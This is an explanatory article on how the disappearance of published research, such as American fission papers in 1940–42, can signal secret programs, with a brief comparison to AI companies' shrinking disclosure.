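# Publication silence as an indicator of secret technology programs, from nuclear fission to frontier AI

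## What is publication silence, and why might it reveal anything?

Publication silence is the absence of published work where an observer would expect some. Historians and intelligence analysts are interested in it because outsiders can sometimes see secrecy begin, even when they can't see the research it hides. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and inferred that other countries were working on a bomb, as the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now invite the same inference when they stop explaining how their systems work.

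### Why scientists publish

An observer can learn something from a scientist's silence because scientists are expected to publish. Their careers depend on credit for discoveries, and publishing in a journal is the main way to get it, as Flier explains in *Credit and Priority in Scientific Discovery*. Being first, which scientists call priority, earns most of the credit, so they also have a reason to publish quickly.

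Both reasons applied in January 1939, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sailed to New York with news of fission. Bohr hoped to keep quiet until the European discoverers had published their papers, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery. The news got out at a Princeton journal club on the day the ship docked. Physicists at Berkeley soon wired the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, asking for publication within about two weeks.

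Funding and open criticism are also reasons to publish. A few physicists in New York, led by the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, tried that spring to persuade colleagues abroad to hold back work that might lead to a bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs why the leading French group refused. Its members expected rivals who published to eclipse them, and feared they would have trouble raising funds for nuclear power if they did not publish first. Szilard understood that withholding papers would hurt younger people, and later suggested extra pay for physicists without a reputation who gave up publishing. British physicists whom Szilard had approached in the mid-1930s objected that interfering with open criticism would corrupt science as well as slow it down.

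So somebody usually loses something by staying silent, and an observer can reasonably ask why they accepted that loss. But the observer first needs a baseline, the rate of publication expected if nobody were hiding anything.

A review of fission research that the Princeton physicist Louis Turner published in January 1940 provides a rough baseline. *Louis Turner's Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (Ptak, 2013) reproduces its 133 references, of which about 104 date from 1939, or two a week. At that rate, a year without papers would be easy to notice. But 1939 was a poor guide to 1940. *Nuclear Fission* (1940), an article in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, describes a "deluge" of papers before the end of February 1939 and adds that the pace had since slackened. A slowdown like this is normal after any great discovery, once many laboratories have done the quick experiments.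 Anyone who expected two papers a week in 1940 would therefore have mistaken some of the normal decline for secrecy.

The baseline also has to allow for ordinary delay. Early in 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris telling a physicist at Columbia University that the experiments of Frédéric Joliot, the head of the French group, were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, but partly by luck, because Joliot began his fission experiments only after the physicist had left Paris, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about. Szilard himself supposed that the secrecy was of the old scientific kind, in which a researcher keeps quiet until a result is ready, so that nobody else can exploit a hint, and then normally publishes it.

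A publication gap is a silence that begins at a datable point, in a field, an institution or an author that used to publish. An observer can compare that date with other events, such as the outbreak of a war or the founding of a committee, but the date is often unclear. Weart dates the near-complete censorship of American fission work to the summer of 1940. Gaylord Harnwell, who chaired the physics department at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote after the war that free research in nuclear physics "ceased abruptly in 1941" (quoted in Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy*, 2012). The dates may differ because Harnwell was describing research and Weart publication, but the difference would have mattered to an analyst who had to choose one.

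Even a well-dated publication gap is only an indicator, an observable fact that makes a hidden activity more or less likely without proving it.

### Where a silence can fall

Silence can cover a whole topic, as when American journals largely stopped publishing work on uranium fission in 1940 but continued to publish other physics. This kind of silence is the most informative to an outsider, because the missing subject is a clue to what somebody might be hiding.

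Silence can also cover an institution, such as a company whose researchers used to appear often at conferences and now rarely do. Something similar has happened across the AI industry. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author, at five AI conferences, peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. An institution's silence may indicate where secret work is being done, but it doesn't identify the subject.

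A named author may stop publishing. Turner's list has four entries for 1939 naming Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who had just moved to Columbia, so a reader might well notice a later year with none. One person's silence is weak evidence, because people fall ill, change jobs and take on administrative work. If a dozen specialists in the same subject stop publishing at the same time, those explanations become much harder to believe.

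Finally, in some fields nobody ever published anything. In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea of a neutron chain reaction, and he later assigned the idea to the Admiralty to keep it out of print. Badash and colleagues find almost nobody else who had seriously considered such a reaction before fission was known. This secrecy left no gap for journal readers to notice, because there was no earlier literature on the subject.

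### What can cause it

Classification is withholding that a government imposes under law. In an early nuclear example, Britain made Szilard's patent secret, although he had asked for this. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* notes that the United States also had an Office of Censorship to screen periodicals during the Second World War.

In self-censorship, researchers or editors agree among themselves to withhold work, without needing a legal order. This is difficult because nearly everyone has to join. A single laboratory that publishes can reveal what the others withheld and take credit for discovering it first.

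These two causes may look identical from outside, and even historians describe the American case differently. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), says that Vannevar Bush, the head of a new federal research committee, blocked further articles on uranium in 1940. Weart attributes the censorship to a group of physicists under Gregory Breit, who arranged it by letter with journal editors, without government participation. In either case, a foreign subscriber to the *Physical Review* would have seen the same absence of uranium papers.

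Companies have a simpler motive for secrecy, which is that explaining their methods helps their competitors. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), some observers pointed out that AI's turn to secrecy coincided with the arrival of economically useful models, and that secrecy might let their creators keep more of the value. A firm with a good product and nothing else to hide has this motive just as much as a firm with an extraordinary hidden breakthrough.

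Researchers also stop publishing for innocent reasons, such as a grant running out, an experiment failing or a group losing interest. But war service may move them from one kind of work to another that is equally secret. The early priorities of Bush's committee included radar, proximity fuzes and anti-submarine warfare, so a nuclear physicist who stopped publishing in 1941 might have been doing secret work unrelated to a nuclear bomb.

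Researchers may also just publish somewhere else. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences declined after 2020. It suggests that industry is moving to cheaper, faster outlets, and warns against reading the decline as a retreat from research. If so, an observer who counts only conference papers will mistake some of this move for silence.

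### When a silence counts as evidence

Because a silence can have many causes, it is evidence of a secret program only if it fits that theory better than it fits the alternatives. Richards Heuer made this point about intelligence work in general in articles for CIA analysts, later collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one. A fall in publications is often similar. It shows that something has changed, but a secret program, a bankrupt sponsor and a new commercial policy would all produce much the same fall.

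The chapter also recommends asking what one should expect to see, and not to see, if each explanation were true. When something expected is missing, it may never have happened, somebody may be concealing it, outsiders may not normally be able to observe it, or nobody may have looked. The last possibility is easy to forget, and a reader with incomplete sources can find apparent silence in any subject.

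The test gives different results for different countries in 1940. According to Weart, after war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain held back work on fission and on anything else of remotely military interest. This was close to blanket secrecy, which is withholding so general that it no longer sets one project apart from another. An observer would therefore have expected British fission papers to be missing whether or not Britain had a bomb project. The American gap was stronger evidence, because the United States was still neutral and its journals had kept printing fission work into 1940. But it might have meant only that physicists feared a German bomb and didn't want to help Germany build one. How much a silence should change an observer's belief depends on probabilities, which can be put into a formula.

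### What AI companies publish

The comparison with AI needs some care, because AI companies publish several kinds of material and can stop publishing one kind while continuing to publish another. A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Its researchers may write academic papers, which describe a method and the experiments behind it in enough detail for other specialists to criticise the work and perhaps repeat it. Many of these papers go through peer review at a conference.

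A technical report resembles a paper, but the company publishes it itself, usually alongside a new model, and decides how much to include. Some reports explain how the company built the model, while others consist mostly of test scores. A system card describes what a particular model can do, how the company tested it for dangerous abilities, and what safeguards surround it. A reader can learn a good deal about the model's risks from a system card but almost nothing about how to build the model.

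Method disclosure means publishing how something was done, while result disclosure means announcing only that it was done. Wartime physicists who stopped publishing generally stopped both. A company can keep its methods secret and still advertise its results to attract customers.

Releasing a model is another kind of disclosure, because outsiders can test the model itself. They usually use it through the company's service, but if the model is open-weight they can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes that most open models come without the data or source code behind them, so even this disclosure is partial.

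Labs also release models some time after building them. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement of GPT-4 before releasing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this case and reports that, of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. These expectations come from a small group and are not evidence that any particular lab is withholding such models. Some participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the wish to make money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The commercial pressure hardly applied to physicists in 1940, who had little to sell.

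### The physics behind the fission story

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium has 92 protons. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, with 143.

The Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission* defines fission as the splitting of a nucleus into fragments when a neutron or other particle strikes it. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in the most energetic chemical reactions. It also frees an average of about 2.5 neutrons, which can split more nuclei and free more neutrons in a chain reaction. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and impurities absorb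 others. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission; otherwise it dies out.

Slow neutrons are good at splitting uranium-235, but fission releases fast neutrons, and uranium-238 tends to absorb them as they slow down. A moderator addresses this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Moderator* defines it as a material, such as graphite or heavy water, that slows neutrons down and so makes fission more likely. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons itself. With one, a large pile of natural uranium can run as a reactor and release controlled energy.

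A reactor is too big to be a bomb, and a chain reaction that relies on slow neutrons would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. A bomb needs fast neutrons and concentrated material. One candidate is uranium-235, but it is chemically identical to uranium-238, so engineers must separate the two by their slight difference in weight. According to Gosling, a single 1940 mass spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram.

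The other candidate is plutonium. When uranium-238 captures a neutron in a reactor, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. According to Gosling, Glenn Seaborg at Berkeley had found by May 1941 that the isotope plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as prone to fission as uranium-235.

Even an unexciting measurement could be worth hiding if later steps depended on it. The number of neutrons carbon absorbs determined whether graphite would work as a moderator, which affected whether natural uranium could run a reactor, and a reactor was the way to plutonium. Weart lists the discoveries that led to the bomb by whether they were published. The existence of fission, the release of two or three neutrons and the role of uranium-235 all appeared in journals in 1939. The suitability of carbon,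 the route to plutonium and the possibility of isolating enough uranium-235 for a bomb all date from the spring of 1940, and physicists kept them out of the journals.

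## How did fission research disappear from Western journals?

Leo Szilard instigated two attempts by physicists to keep fission results out of print. In the spring of 1939, a small group tried to suppress the news that fission releases neutrons, but gave up within a month. A larger group later kept the decisive results of 1940 out of print.

### Szilard's first attempt

Szilard had worked out his scheme before anyone knew of fission. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. He expected little support and wrote at the time, Weart reports, that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

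When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, one group at Columbia University agreed almost at once to keep quiet because of the international implications. John Dunning, who had just confirmed the effect there, recorded the agreement in his notebook on 27 January. Badash and colleagues quote the entry and add that the group had no chance of suppressing the news. Bohr and Fermi had discussed fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and a Washington newspaper put it on the front page on 28 January.

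Szilard wanted to keep secret only whether fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He first had to persuade Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a typescript of his recollections, Szilard says that the physicist Isidor Rabi took the request for secrecy to Fermi and came back with the answer "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent, and Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if one may die of it.

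On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, raised the idea of stopping publication, and said he would cable if the physicists in New York agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but he wrote nothing about secrecy. The French therefore had a personal appeal from Szilard, who had no job, and evidence from Fermi that they had competition. When weeks passed without a cable, they concluded that Szilard had probably abandoned the idea.

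Szilard meanwhile looked for the neutrons himself. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and on 3 March ran an experiment at Columbia with Walter Zinn. They had to fire neutrons at uranium to split it, then distinguish the neutrons released by fission from the ones they had fired. They put the radium inside a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons they detected had to come from fission. They found about two for each neutron that the uranium absorbed, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson reached a similar result by another method. A chain reaction now looked possible, though only barely.

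Both teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and agreed to ask for an indefinite delay. Then they learned that Joliot's team had just announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

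Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was the figure that mattered. He also thought silence would give the Americans an advantage, because they could read Joliot's results without revealing their own, and he expected this to force Joliot to stop publishing eventually. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who administered the department.

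While Pegram took his time, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, sent a telegram on 31 March to Weisskopf's friend Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also knew of the plan, and because he saw nearly every important American physics paper, he could put newcomers in touch with the group. Bohr had doubts but agreed to go along, which left only the French to agree.

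### Why the French published

Around 5 April the French team cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but had come too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about neutron work by Richard Roberts's group in Washington. Szilard answered that Roberts had seen delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus emit seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. He added that Roberts's group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot replied in his final cable that he had studied the question and favoured publishing now.

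*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. This makes the failure look like an accident of timing. Weart, who used Joliot's papers and the recollections of Joliot's colleagues, finds broader reasons.

The French feared for their priority and their funding, but they also doubted that the pact would hold. It had no precedent, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more credible. The French expected copies of papers passed around four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle. The team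 expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, because physicists then imagined a bomb as a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Weart thinks they were entirely right about that kind of bomb. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235.

These were good reasons given what anyone knew in April 1939, and Bohr and Fermi shared several of them. But the French seem to have underestimated how much their next paper would matter. They sent it to *Nature* on 7 April, and it appeared on 22 April with an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. That estimate made a chain reaction look easier than the Columbia estimate of about two had suggested, and easier than it was, since the true average is about 2.5.

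In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programs in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, where the evidence is weaker. He judges that the scheme had come "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, secrecy might have gained months rather than years, because although few laboratories could do the experiment, three teams in two cities had done it within weeks of each other.

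Pegram decided that the Columbia papers should be published. He later told Szilard that he had relied on a report from Rabi. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois already knew the results, and had concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard had told Goldhaber about them in confidence.

After all the cables and meetings, the paper by Szilard and Zinn was only two weeks late, and readers of the *Physical Review* would have noticed almost nothing. Szilard's surviving correspondence with Tate, the editor, and Mitchell, the publications manager, includes a notice of 28 March 1939 moving the paper from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue.

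### Silence in wartime Europe, publication in America

War stopped the publication of fission research in France, Germany and Britain, achieving much of what Szilard's arguments had not. According to Weart, physicists in the United States, the Soviet Union and other neutral countries went on publishing almost as before.

Germany kept its reactor research secret, but its chemists continued to publish on fission. *Partial Bibliography on Nuclear Fission and Transuranic Elements* (Ptak, 2015) reproduces a reading list that the physicist William Stephens published in 1948, which includes German fission papers from every year between 1940 and 1943. Most of them concern the chemistry of fission products, the lighter elements left after uranium splits, which Otto Hahn had studied from the beginning. A foreign reader who checked only whether German fission papers were still appearing would have found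 many of them.

In the United States, Szilard hoped that the government would handle secrecy. He and Albert Einstein had prompted President Roosevelt to appoint a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It met in October 1939 and promised $6,000 for materials, but by February 1940 Szilard had heard nothing more. He recalled that between June 1939 and April 1940 nobody in the country did any experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible. If he was right, any lack of new results that an outsider noticed early in 1940 was due to a lack of money.

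In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it until he gave permission. It was the first important American fission paper to be missing from the journals. According to his recollections, the paper was also a way to put pressure on Washington, through the threat that it would be published. He showed a copy to Einstein, who wrote in a letter that the work would appear in print unless it was "held up" and asked whether something ought to be done. *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces Einstein's letter.

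The committee met again in late April. According to Weart, the government still refused to act, and an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. But on 23 May Szilard wrote to Tate that Briggs, as chairman of a committee on which government departments were represented, had asked him to delay the paper. Nobody had issued a legal order, but a request from the head of a presidential committee was more than an agreement among colleagues, so the line between self-censorship and official secrecy was already blurred. In the same letter Szilard predicted that more such papers would arrive, with or without a request for delay, and offered to consult his colleagues about what to do.

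He was soon proved right. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had found element 93, later named neptunium, after bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step toward plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

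### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a theorist at the University of Wisconsin, had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat on a committee of its research arm, the National Research Council, where he proposed that scientists control publication in American journals. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The Council set up a Reference Committee covering every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its first subcommittee, on uranium fission. Interviewed by Weart for *Gregory Breit* (1975), he recalled giving the subcommittee a name that referred to isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and leaving Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

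The procedure was simple:

1. A journal editor who received a paper on fission, and doubted whether it was safe to print, sent a copy to Breit or to the main committee's chairman.
2. Breit usually circulated it by mail to the members of the subcommittee.
3. The members considered whether the journal should publish it, and Breit told the editor the outcome.
4. If they held it back, a limited number of researchers could still read it in manuscript.

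Breit also told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This answered the objection that had helped defeat the 1939 scheme, because a physicist who withheld a discovery would still have a dated record of it. The military situation also helped. France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

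The arrangement was legally independent of the government, as Weart describes it, and Smyth also calls it purely voluntary. Smyth lists six men on the uranium subcommittee: Breit, Briggs, Pegram, Wigner, Jesse Beams and Harold Urey. But all except Wigner also sat on the government's Uranium Committee after Roosevelt placed it under Vannevar Bush in June 1940. Largely the same people were choosing which papers to withhold and recommending which research the government should fund, which may explain why historians credit the American silence sometimes to Breit's volunteers and sometimes to Bush.

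The promise of later publication took almost six years to keep. In March 1946 Tate sent the printer a group of papers that authors had voluntarily withheld, and he sent Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of eighteen. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the correspondence. Condon thought further delay would harm research but wanted Tate to check, given the "spy scare hysteria" of the time. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, replied that a paper belonged to its author and that Tate had no legal duty to ask anyone, though a prudent editor would do so. Many of the papers appeared in the April issue, including two letters by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had held since January and March 1941.

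Szilard had campaigned for secrecy since 1935, but when he prepared a shortened version of his reactor paper that spring, he still wanted credit for being first. He had corrected an error a few days after submitting the paper in 1940, and had mailed himself a photographic copy of the new page to get a postmark. He now sent that page to Tate as proof and suggested changing the date of the whole paper from 16 to 21 February 1940.

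### What the withheld papers would have revealed

Szilard's paper was the most comprehensive of the early ones. A foreign physicist would have learned from its title alone, "Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon", that the Americans were considering carbon as a moderator. Szilard included detailed calculations for a reactor and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. Weart thinks its publication would have greatly encouraged reactor research in several countries.

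In late April 1940 Szilard persuaded Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis, which the printer had already typeset. The thesis was about the absorption of neutrons in uranium, which Smyth explains was important for reactor design. As a neutron slows down, it passes through certain energies at which uranium-238 is very likely to absorb it without splitting. In a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, the neutron loses only a little energy between encounters with uranium, so it will probably meet uranium at one of these energies. If engineers instead put the uranium in large, widely spaced lumps in the moderator, the neutron can lose much more energy between lumps and skip past these energies. Engineers needed good measurements of the absorption to work out the best size and spacing of the lumps. Anderson had published a letter on this subject in the *Physical Review* earlier in the year,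 so a careful reader might have expected a longer paper to follow.

Louis Turner, who wrote the January 1940 review, sent Szilard another paper, "Atomic Energy from U238", in late May. In it, Turner explained how a reactor would turn uranium-238 into what is now called plutonium, and argued that the new element should split easily. Szilard wrote later that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this. He told Turner that his own paper was secret, implying an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to wait.

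Three weeks later McMillan and Abelson published half of the idea anyway. German chemists followed it up, and in 1942 *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a leading German journal, published three papers on separating or isolating element 93. The next step remained secret in America. By July 1941 Lawrence was reporting to a government review committee that element 94, plutonium, underwent fission with slow neutrons and that large amounts might make a "super bomb". Anyone comparing the two literatures in 1942 could have seen that the Berkeley group had announced element 93 two years earlier and had then published nothing about what it decayed into. An observer can learn more from a missing sequel like this than from a fall in the number of papers, because it points to a specific question that the researchers had every reason to pursue.

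### The carbon figure

The most argued-over secret was carbon's neutron absorption cross section, a measure of how likely a carbon nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. Anderson and Fermi measured it in the spring of 1940. Szilard urged Fermi not to publish the result, and recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper". Pegram, who had let the 1939 papers go to print, this time asked Fermi to keep the result secret.

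The figure for carbon's neutron absorption mattered because a reactor has few neutrons to spare. Smyth explains this with the multiplication factor, k, the number of new neutrons fission produces divided by the number present before. If 100 neutrons lead to 105, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if they lead to 99, k is 0.99 and the reaction dies out. Every neutron that carbon absorbs lowers k, so a modest error in the carbon figure could make a workable reactor look impossible.

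Weart lists the suitability of carbon among the discoveries of spring 1940, but the physicists who had made the measurement were more cautious. In August 1940 Pegram reported that they had not definitely proved a chain reaction possible and were even further from disproving it. As late as the autumn of 1941, Fermi reported a k of only about 0.87, based on a large test structure of graphite and uranium oxide. His colleagues agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but nobody was certain it would pass 1.

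Weart argues that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurements later in 1940, and Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded in a secret report of January 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, in which deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. They never obtained enough heavy water. The French physicists who escaped to England also favoured it, and the British followed them. Weart suggests that the American result could have redirected all these groups.

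He is probably right about reactors, but a better moderator would not necessarily have given Germany a bomb. The historian Mark Walker argued in 1989 that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because Nazi officials and German scientists believed that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for use in the war. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally thought the secretly recorded conversations of captured German physicists confirmed his analysis. If Walker is right, a correct carbon figure might have given Germany a working reactor without leading it to start a full-scale bomb program. But a working reactor would have been a strong argument for spending more, so the correct figure could still have led to such a program indirectly.

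By 1944 the Germans seem to have stopped keeping their measurement of slow-neutron absorption in carbon secret. That year the *Zeitschrift für Physik* published a paper on the subject by Bothe and Jensen, which is included in Stephens's list. The Americans had by then been running carbon-moderated reactors for more than a year and were still publishing nothing about them.

### When could a reader have noticed?

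Nobody appears to have kept a running count of fission papers at the time, but two lists allow a rough one. Turner's review, the baseline used earlier, has 39 entries from the *Physical Review* for 1939, and Stephens's list covers the following years. The table counts the entries in both lists from the *Physical Review* and from German and Austrian journals.

| Year | *Physical Review* | German and Austrian journals |
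|---|---|---|
| 1939 (Turner's list) | 39 | 16 |
| 1940 (Stephens's list) | 34 | 9 |
| 1941 (Stephens's list) | 24 | 8 |
| 1942 (Stephens's list) | 0 | 9 |
| 1943 (Stephens's list) | 0 | 14 |

These numbers are approximate because the two men may have defined a fission paper differently, some entries are short letters, and Stephens called his list partial. The zeros are still unlikely to be oversights, since Stephens was an American physicist who had published on fission in the *Physical Review* himself and probably would not have missed two whole years of fission papers.

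Weart writes that Breit imposed "total censorship" within a few weeks in the summer of 1940, but adds that the committee passed papers it thought innocuous. Surprisingly, the number of *Physical Review* entries in Stephens barely changed at first. There were 16 for the first half of 1940, 18 for the second half and 16 for the first half of 1941. The number then fell to 8 in the second half of 1941 and to none in 1942.

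Foreign authors explain part of this. Seven of the 18 entries for late 1940 came from Copenhagen, Tokyo or the Soviet Union, compared with one of the 16 for the first half of the year. Six of the 11 American papers appeared in the first 200 pages of the half-yearly volume, probably in July, so their authors may well have submitted them before Breit's plan took effect. But American physicists published another 11 fission papers in the first half of 1941, when the committee was well established.

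The subject matter had changed. Early in 1940 the journal had printed papers on secondary neutrons from uranium, neutron capture, and fission in separated isotopes, all directly relevant to reactors or bombs. A year later most of the titles concerned how far fission fragments travel, which radioactive products they leave, and what happens when particles other than neutrons strike uranium, with exceptions such as George Placzek's 1941 paper on the diffusion of slow neutrons. A reader counting papers would have seen nothing unusual until late 1941, but a specialist who read the titles and asked what had happened to chain-reaction research could have become suspicious about a year earlier. The change in subject matter may also explain why Harnwell remembered research ceasing in 1941, while Weart dates the censorship to 1940.

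By 1942 secrecy was no longer the only reason for the missing papers. Smyth notes that war work absorbed so many physicists that hardly any papers reached Breit's committee. TIME's *Hush Hushed* (1942) reported that nearly three in four American physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year before. Technical journals were as much as 50 per cent thinner, and a meeting of the American Physical Society heard 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. If fission papers had declined at the same rate, their number would have fallen from 24 in 1941 to between about 8 and 12. It fell to zero instead, but an observer who ignored the general decline would have overstated how unusual that was.

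The popular press, meanwhile, kept writing about atomic power. The online discussion *Perception of fission in the US in the 1940's* describes a long front-page article in the *New York Times* in 1940, prompted by letters in the *Physical Review* on the fission of uranium-235, and an article by the science reporter William Laurence in the *Saturday Evening Post* that September. Laurence's article appeared about three months after Breit began writing to editors. Breit's committee had no control over newspapers, and wartime press censorship had not yet begun. Anyone who read both the popular press and the journals could see that Americans were still interested in fission, so lost interest was a poor explanation for the missing papers.

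During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. It added that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. A foreign intelligence officer who read this could have learned that censorship existed and where some of the hidden work was being done, without inferring either from the journals.

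## What did Soviet physicists infer, and did the inference start the Soviet bomb?

Soviet physicists learned of fission from foreign journals in February 1939, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where many of the Soviet bomb's future designers worked. Before the end of the year, two theorists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, were publishing their own papers on chain reactions. They and their colleagues followed Western research closely, so they were well placed to notice if publication stopped.

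### What the open papers taught them

The most useful foreign paper came from Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham. He worked out how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and wondered whether to publish it. David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes what followed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Peierls and Otto Frisch based a secret memorandum on the paper, which led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, six physicists who were to find out whether a bomb was possible. Zeldovich and Khariton used the same paper to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms in 1941. The British committee's secret figure that summer was 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms).

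Zeldovich and Khariton put their figure in the second part of a review article. A Soviet journal had printed the first part in 1941, but Germany invaded in June, and the second part did not appear until 1983. After the invasion, Soviet fission research almost stopped because the physicists joined the army or did urgent war work, such as protecting ships from magnetic mines. A foreign physicist waiting for the second part might have mistaken this innocent silence for a sign of a secret bomb program, an error called a false positive.

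Soviet scientists had made a similar mistake about the West a year earlier, while Western papers were still appearing. In July 1940 the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and two other members of the Academy of Sciences wrote to Nikolai Bulganin, a deputy head of the government. They wrote that Britain, the United States and Germany were "feverishly working on these problems" and had assigned huge sums to them (quoted in Shamberg 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). They asked for state reserves of uranium, a powerful cyclotron and an urgent start on separating isotopes. The Academy set up a Uranium Commission that year to coordinate research.

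Vernadsky and his colleagues greatly overestimated the American effort, which had barely begun. In a common account, Vernadsky had received a press cutting from America about uranium, but in the letter he and his colleagues cited only "information". Whatever their source, they believed in large foreign programs before anyone in the Soviet Union pointed to missing papers.

The government did little in response to such appeals. In 1940 three physicists in Kharkov submitted a design for a uranium bomb to the defence ministry. Khariton later examined the design and concluded that it had nothing to do with a real bomb. Nikolai Semenov, who directed the institute where Khariton worked, also wrote to a ministry to urge faster work on a bomb. Shamberg recounts that officials practically ignored both. In February 1941 one of the Kharkov physicists made a last appeal, Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A.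 Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. Most Soviet experts thought practical nuclear energy was at least 15 to 20 years away, so officials had some reason to put these letters aside.

### What Flerov noticed

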